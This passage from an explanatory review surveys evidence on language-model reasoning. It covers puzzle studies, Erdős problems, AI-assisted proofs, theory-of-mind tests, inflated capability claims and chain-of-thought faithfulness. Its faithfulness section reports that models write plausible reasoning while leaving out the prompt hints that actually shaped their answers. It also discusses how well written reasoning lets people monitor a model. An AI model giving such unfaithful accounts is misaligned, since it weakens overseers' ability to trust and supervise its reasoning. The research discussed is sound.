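| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 95% | 89% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Changing the names and numbers was the most direct test for memorised answers, but it had the least effect. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-mini's rose. Most of the smaller models lost several points, which may mean that some of the original questions were in their training data. However, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the differences would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

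The irrelevant clauses are much stronger evidence of a weakness, because they lowered every model's score substantially. The errors might instead reflect a reasonable assumption that every number matters, since school exercises rarely include useless information. Some questions do invite this reading. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a person might also subtract the donated items. But when the researchers showed two small models eight solved examples in which the right answer ignored such a clause, Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

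Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. Their own results gave some reason for caution, because adding two conditions to the questions halved the small models' scores but did not lower that of o1-preview, which also handled irrelevant clauses best. In another experiment, they trained the small model Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition, and it got worse at questions with two. They took this to suggest that more training data would not improve the reasoning of language models, though one small model is weak evidence for such a general claim.

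### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 some of the same researchers turned to reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
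- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n of each colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Simulators checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11, typically making its first mistake around the fourth move.

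Two other findings were more surprising. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, its written reasoning became shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the complete solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

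The general press quickly picked up the study. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) cite coverage in The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal, and say that critics of AI took the results as conclusive evidence that reasoning models don't reason. The Guardian's headline was about puzzles "a child can do". A child can learn the Tower of Hanoi, but solving it with ten disks takes at least 1,023 moves, and few people would write them all down without a mistake.

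### The joke reply and the real errors

Alex Lawsen wrote the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with the model Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that he meant the paper as a joke, that it was full of errors, and that he was surprised by how many people took it seriously. But the paper did identify a real flaw in Apple's tests. Apple's researchers had given the models zero for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which mathematicians had already shown to have no solution.

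Apple's revised paper leaves these puzzles out. The reason it gives is that the "puzzle dynamics" shift at six pairs, where a boat for four is needed. This admits the mistake rather indirectly. But the researchers are right that the mistake doesn't affect their main result for this puzzle, because most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen's other main objection was that long answers run into limits on output. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution takes roughly

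10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens.

A full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The limit was 64,000, so no model could have listed a full solution for 13 disks, and the revised paper drops everything above 12. But models were already failing at eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen noticed this too and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short, since some had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some of the failures, but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255.

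Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. He ran only a few trials, but nearly all of the programs worked. This shows that the models could produce a correct method. However, as Shojaee and colleagues point out in their reply to critics, the program is a standard exercise that must appear many times in the models' training data.

### What reruns of the puzzles found

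Models still failed when they could solve a puzzle in short instalments, which suggests that length was not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that shifted disks back and forth. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse either.

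The results for River Crossing were very different, and they show that a puzzle's size is a poor guide to how much reasoning it requires. With only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat that size allows a simple routine in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across, one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but no search. The hardest puzzle for the model had only five pairs and a boat for three, where there are very few ways to succeed.

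The suddenness of the collapse is also weaker evidence than it seems. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, start from the hypothesis that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while pattern matching should fail abruptly. But they also give a formula that undermines this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi is about

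p^(2ⁿ − 1),

the same calculation that can make steady progress look like a sudden jump in ability.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its accuracy would collapse between five and eight disks even if its method stayed the same. The accuracy of a person who applied the rules carefully but not perfectly would fall in the same way.

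But the formula doesn't explain everything. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake would come equally early in large and small puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Its individual moves were less reliable with twelve disks, though the rule for choosing them was the same. This and the models' failure to benefit from a written method are the Apple paper's best evidence that the models weren't simply executing a procedure they knew.

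Later models have raised the limit but not removed it. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and found that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lasted longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also collapsed. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in two leading models on problems that require many exact steps. The models became much more reliable when they could write and run code.

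Whether tools should count is partly a question of definition. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model with a student in a calculus exam, where software would defeat the purpose because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter. A test should exclude tools if it is meant to measure what the network can do by itself, and allow them if it is meant to measure what AI systems can do.

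Reasoning models without tools do become unreliable at some long, exact procedures, even ones they can describe, as Apple's study found. The study's claim about fundamental barriers has held up much less well. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem, so length alone is no barrier. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a more serious reply to Apple, places the study in a long line of papers that found real limitations, many of which seem to have eased as models grew. It advises readers not to let one more such paper change their minds much about the fundamental limits of language models.

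### The ten Erdős problems

Open problems in mathematics, unlike puzzles with known answers, can show whether a model can find something new, provided that the problems really are unsolved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve the more obscure ones and leave difficult ones that mark the limits of what mathematicians know.

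In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to look for earlier work on one of these problems. He told Scientific American that it simply pointed him to an existing reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then found forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

Sellke announced this in a post that described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, he wrote that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally did not know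 of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Bloom's correction was accurate and limited to the case, but some commentators drew a broader lesson. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The last claim seems unfair because, by Sawhney's account, the model had pointed to the literature and Weil had presented the solutions as new.

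The episode showed how ten particular solutions had come about, and that an executive had not checked before posting. Nobody had tested whether GPT-5 or its successors could solve an open problem, so the episode didn't show that they couldn't. It also couldn't support a conclusion about the path to superintelligence.

AI systems began to solve such problems within months. The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, wrote that AI had solved number 728 "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt. Tao and others found similar results with similar proofs in the literature, but not this one. Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress, estimated that AI tools had helped solve about 100 problems since October. Mostly the tools helped by searching the literature, as in Sawhney's case, but often a model combined existing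 theorems into a new or better solution. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

Tao also warned against reading too much into these successes. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises the caveats in his record. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones, so a problem may have gone unsolved for 50 years simply because it attracted no attention. Several times, someone found an earlier published solution only after an AI system had "solved" the problem.

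A later benchmark addresses these concerns by fixing the problems in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a set of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each system works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), both of which no mathematician had solved before.

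### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Much harder problems fell in the second half of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which Bernhard Riemann extended to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers occur, so the hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. Riemann proposed it in 1859.

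In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new result about the zeta function from an unreleased version of Claude. The result was a by-product of the model's unsuccessful attempt to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and the checking. Jarred Sumner set the problem and steered the work, and two mathematicians at Anthropic, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result and put it in context. Another employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

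Journalists had to explain that this was not a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* did so correctly, but it also said that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anyone could check the first statement by reading the paper, but the second depended on how far away an undiscovered proof was. A proof was found three months later.

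On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

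A proof checker can't confirm that the theorem it has checked is the one people care about. Yates (2026) pointed this out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. But the statement of the hypothesis is short, so experts can check it themselves without reading the 17 million lines. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean language and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day.

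Williams's title credits an Anthropic mathematician, whereas Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. He started in a simpler area of mathematics and steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says a crucial suggestion late in the argument came from Claude. This collaboration between an expert and a model doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof without him.

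People also contributed to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that OpenAI announced a solution written entirely in Lean in September. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results with Alpöge. Those results built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time.

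These results refute the claim that language models cannot find new mathematics. The narrower claim that they cannot do so without people is harder to assess. People chose the problems and guided much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but on the Erdős benchmark GPT-6 Astra was given only the problem and a budget.

The results also count against the claim that models only imitate reasoning, at least as its supporters define reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues asked for logical steps towards a novel goal, and Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as a sequence of valid steps from a starting point to a goal. A computer-checked proof consists of valid steps, and nobody had reached these goals before. A model could have copied individual techniques from its training data, as mathematicians copy from each other, but it couldn't have copied the proofs.

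### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reader can accept all these proofs and still doubt that the models reason as people do. John Pavlus made this case in a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, where he admits to "intellectual whiplash". First, Apple's researchers reported that reasoning models' performance collapsed completely on simple puzzles. Then reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt. Pavlus thinks the scientific interpretation of what these systems are doing is far from settled.

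In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it and should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Those psychologists can't assume that a correct response shows understanding, because an animal may be responding to something the experimenter overlooked, as the horse Clever Hans did.

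How a model finds a proof matters very little if Lean can check it, because a lucky guess that passes the checker is still a valid proof. The model's reasoning matters when someone has to predict whether it will be right next time. A model that answered 93% of the original school questions correctly still subtracted the small kiwis, and its score on the original questions didn't indicate that it would make this mistake. Someone who relies on the model for a question nobody can check would not know if it had made a similar mistake.

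In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described this problem more generally as a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could contribute to this gap, because it suits mathematics and code much better than, say, deciding which research question is worth asking. Automatic checkers, which don't exist for business plans or historical interpretations, could also contribute after training. With a checker, a system can try a thousand arguments, discard the 999 that fail and present the one that works, so it can be reliable as a whole even if most of its attempts are wrong.

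The gap is therefore a good reason not to infer from the Riemann proof that models are equally good at everything that requires thought. People are also more reliable when they can check their work, so the gap isn't evidence that models do no reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the difficulty of measuring open-ended work, where experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

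Explaining the Riemann proof was itself an open-ended task. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

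## Which accepted claims of ability later fell?

Since 2023, several claims have credited language models with things they had not done. One was the announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Others were that models understood what people believe, beat nine in ten law graduates in an exam, learned a language without training on it, and accurately explained their own reasoning. These claims came from universities and leading companies, and fairly simple checks were enough to overturn most of them.

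### False beliefs and a bag of popcorn

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In the best known, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket will say that Sally will look there.

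In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Michal Kosinski (2023) of Stanford University gave 40 tasks of this kind to a series of language models. He reported that the first GPT-3 model solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, the level of a seven-year-old, and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. Bubeck and colleagues (2023) went further and credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced theory of mind".

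In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly continued that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to these stories that made the original answers wrong. GPT-3.5 usually gave the original answers anyway, as he reported in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023).

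| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
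| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The last row is the most informative. GPT-3.5 may have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place, and applied this even to the person who had put the cat where it was. Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply.

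Ullman also had to correct his own paper. He had reported that GPT-3.5 also failed when asked, after the text about the transparent bag, what Sam loves eating. In fact it favoured popcorn, the correct answer, by 58% to 36%. The mistake apparently came from an accidental double space in the prompt, which reversed the model's answer.

Kosinski responded by making his test harder. The revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), adds control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because she has looked inside the bag. It also swaps the contents and the label. A model now has to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, and GPT-4's from 95% to 75%.

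Stricter scoring could account for much of GPT-3.5's fall, because a model that gets each prompt right 90% of the time would get all 16 right only about 19% of the time if its errors were independent. But the control stories were meant to catch the kind of error Ullman had found. According to the paper's change log, performance dropped but "the results and the conclusions remain the same". This is hard to accept for GPT-3.5, which had gone from the level of a seven-year-old to failing four tasks out of five. GPT-4's 75% matched the performance of six-year-olds in past studies, but those children had not taken the new test.

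### People fail the altered stories too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did badly on them, as Ullman had found, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. A wrong answer to one of these stories is therefore not enough to show that a system lacks a theory of mind.

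In their main tests, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, and worse only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 typically replied that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right, so its low score had come from caution. Meta's LLaMA2-70B beat the human participants on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was biased towards saying that people didn't know.

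Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think the two sides have been asking different questions. Most of the favourable evidence shows that models give the same answers as people, while most of the unfavourable evidence is meant to show that they reach those answers by a different method. Both can be true, just as a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

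Ullman had already argued in 2023 that people could reasonably doubt a machine's theory of mind even if it passed every test. On that view no score can settle the matter, but evidence about a model's internal activity might. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked for such evidence, mainly in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They compared three kinds of problem with the same structure:

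- A character looks away while someone moves an object.
- A photograph shows a scene that has since changed.
- A line of Python code copies a list, and a later line changes the original but not the copy.

In all three, the model has to report an earlier state of affairs that has since changed. The researchers found that much the same attention heads in the middle of the network detected the mismatch in each case, and heads in later layers then retrieved the answer. They also took the typical change in activity that a mismatch caused in the photograph problems and added it to those heads while the model processed a story about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the change taken from the belief stories did (23.2 against 20.9, measured in the model's output scores). The change taken from Python code had an effect of 15.6.

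Memorising the Sally-Anne story can't easily explain why the same attention heads work on code. But the model's method seems to differ from a person's, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has additional machinery just for beliefs. Whether a general mismatch detector counts as theory of mind depends largely on how the term is defined.

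### The bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test usually required to practise law in the United States. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* repeated this as the 90th percentile and put GPT-3.5 at the 10th. According to Tech Brew (2024), a separate paper gave GPT-4's score as 297, high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

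Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 297 is close to the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the February exam in Illinois. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score well below the general population of candidates. Tech Brew reports that GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on the essays when compared with people who took a recent July exam. Boing Boing (2024) quotes Martínez's estimates that, among people taking the exam for the first time, GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

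The researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They could fairly point out that GPT-4's score of 297 hasn't changed, and that score is enough to tell whether it could pass. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, says the best comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The right group depends on the purpose, but a February group full of people who had already failed once is a poor choice for almost any purpose. Readers also couldn't tell from "top 10%" that OpenAI had used that group.

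### A perfect score at MIT

*Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, June 2023) described a collection of 4,550 questions from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. It reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had a "perfect solve rate" on a test set drawn from the collection. Several of the paper's 15 authors were MIT professors, and it spread quickly on social media.

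Three MIT students, Neil Deshmukh, Raunak Chowdhuri and David Koplow, then examined the data. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked*, which summarises a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, says they found "glaring problems" that in their opinion amounted to letting the model cheat. The prompts included solved examples, which is a normal technique, but some were nearly identical to the question GPT-4 was supposed to answer and so gave the answer away. GPT-4 had also graded its own work.

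Analytics India Magazine's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* reports that some questions were incomplete, so GPT-4 could not have answered them correctly. This was the most decisive discovery, and it required no knowledge of AI, because a perfect score on a test with unanswerable questions proves that something is wrong with the grading. Iddo Drori, one of the authors, withdrew the paper nine days after it first appeared.

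### A language that was in the data

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google model had "adapted on its own" after it was asked questions in Bengali, which it supposedly had not been trained on. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said on the programme that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". Al-Sibai repeated the story as fact in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On* and compared the model to a possessed human.

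Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, checked Google's own publications. BuzzFeed News reported that she pointed out that the model, PaLM, had trained on Bengali, which made up 0.026% of its data. Google trained PaLM on about 780 billion tokens, so the Bengali part came to roughly 200 million, the equivalent of hundreds of books. Bender objected to the other half of the claim, and AIwire (2023) reports that she called "all of Bengali" disingenuous and asked how anyone could test it.

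Bender and Mitchell were right here, as anyone could confirm by looking up a number in a published paper, though they had overstated some of their own claims about what language models lack. Only some of the coverage included the correction. Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) mentions it directly under a headline that still makes the false claim.

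A more modest version of the claim may well be true, since a model that has learned a lot from English could plausibly need much less Bengali than a model starting from nothing. Google's *Understanding the world through language* had said that PaLM could answer questions in new languages "with very little additional training data". The broadcast turned this into a claim that no data was needed.

### Is written reasoning a true account?

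Asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and the steps look like a record of how it reached those answers. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) write in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that researchers at first hoped to use such text to catch models that cheat at their tasks. This works only if the text mentions what influenced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned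 the cue that caused the bias. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising an answer that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

"Reasoning models don't always say what they think", a 2025 Anthropic paper, found that two reasoning models usually didn't mention hints that had changed their answers. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint about the answer, and counted only cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning models might have been expected to do better, since their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers.

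Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary benchmarks. One sign of unfaithful reasoning was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were unfaithful less often than other models, but they still were sometimes. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison that also found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the comparison used only one kind of hint.

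These experiments refute the idea that written reasoning is a complete account, but they don't show that it is worthless. If the prompt gives the answer away, the model can use that answer without writing anything down, so the test covers the cases where the written reasoning matters least. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this argument in a 2025 post, which *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites under the title "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (CoT stands for chain of thought). When METR made the hints so complicated that models had to do some work to exploit them, the models nearly always wrote that work down.

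*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) shows how much a model can depend on what it writes. In the experiment, 28 models played a text-based game in which people walk in and out of a room and move objects between containers. For half a point, the player can ask a teammate what a container holds or tell the teammate what it holds. If the player left the room before the others did, its information may be out of date, so it should ask. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance, but several recent models did as well as people when they reasoned in writing. The text must therefore have contributed something that the network did not work out in a single pass.

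This still doesn't make every sentence of the written reasoning accurate. *Lie to Me* also cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the text to supervise the model. Reasoning can appear faithful but omit the factor the reader most needs to know about. It is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a long problem than of whether it took an easy shortcut.

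### What later models can do

Kosinski's original claim now fits the evidence much better than it did when he made it. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so models could not have seen them in training. On ten questions covering most of the alterations, four reasoning models scored between 8.5 and 10 out of 10, and Claude with its reasoning switched off scored 7. But on four questions in which the character could simply see where the object was, because the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them, GPT-5 scored 1 out of 4 and the others scored 0. In its written reasoning, Claude called one of these a "classic false belief task", which suggests that the familiar story still misled it. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because they can't picture the scene.

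Plain models stayed fragile for longer. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on false-belief stories chosen to be difficult.

Newer tests require a model to use what it infers about other people instead of just describing it. In Ackerman's game, a player should tell its teammate where an object is only if the teammate believes it is somewhere else. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but the most recent ones matched the human players. Adding irrelevant events to the stories did not consistently change these models' scores, but adding changes to what the characters knew lowered them. This is what one would expect if the models were tracking what the characters knew. The human group had only ten people, and Ackerman used it just to confirm that the game was playable.

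Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games against a computer opponent that adapts to the player. GPT-5 did about as well as people in one game and better in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 earned far less than people in the first game, an average of 18.5 per round. This badly underestimated its ability, because when the researchers told it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human result.

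*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. Two copies of a model tried to choose the same word from a list without communicating. Each copy had a profession, and the best choice depended on who knew whose. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time when at least one copy knew the other's profession. When only one did, most of the other models, which were much smaller, chose the intended word only 20% to 30% of the time. When neither did, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other copy knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also generated the word lists, which may have given it an advantage.

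GPT-5 sometimes differs from people by avoiding their mistakes. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that someone else will look there. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 did not show this bias and assigned almost 100% probability to the place that matched the character's belief. GPT-3.5 had already matched people on the standard false-belief questions that Strachan and colleagues used, so the clearest gain since then is on altered stories like Ullman's. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes leading models' performance as brittle, and adds that a model that correctly predicts what someone believes doesn't always act on the prediction.

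GPT-4 could already pass the bar exam in 2023, and a stronger model might well rank in the top 10%, but showing this would require comparing it with a representative group of candidates. The Bengali claim is harder to make true by building a better model. As long as developers train on text from the whole web, fluency in a language with a large written literature is no evidence that a model learned the language without being trained on it.

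Models that contribute to new proofs in research mathematics can very probably solve nearly all ordinary exercises in an undergraduate course. But a score of 100% on the original MIT test set would still be wrong, because some of its questions have no answer.

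## How far have researchers' opinions moved?

Showing that most specialists have changed their minds about a claim requires knowing what they believed before and after. Experimental results aren't enough, because an experiment can refute a claim about language models without changing many researchers' minds, and opinion can change without a decisive experiment. Researchers have surveyed their colleagues several times since 2022, but mostly about understanding, intelligence and the prospects for human-level AI, which are broader than the claims that experiments have tested.

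"Consensus" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what most people in a field believe or what they assume their colleagues believe. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who have surveyed their own profession, suggest that received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think".

### An even split in 2022

Their work inspired the most careful survey of language researchers, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that studies and builds software for human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified.

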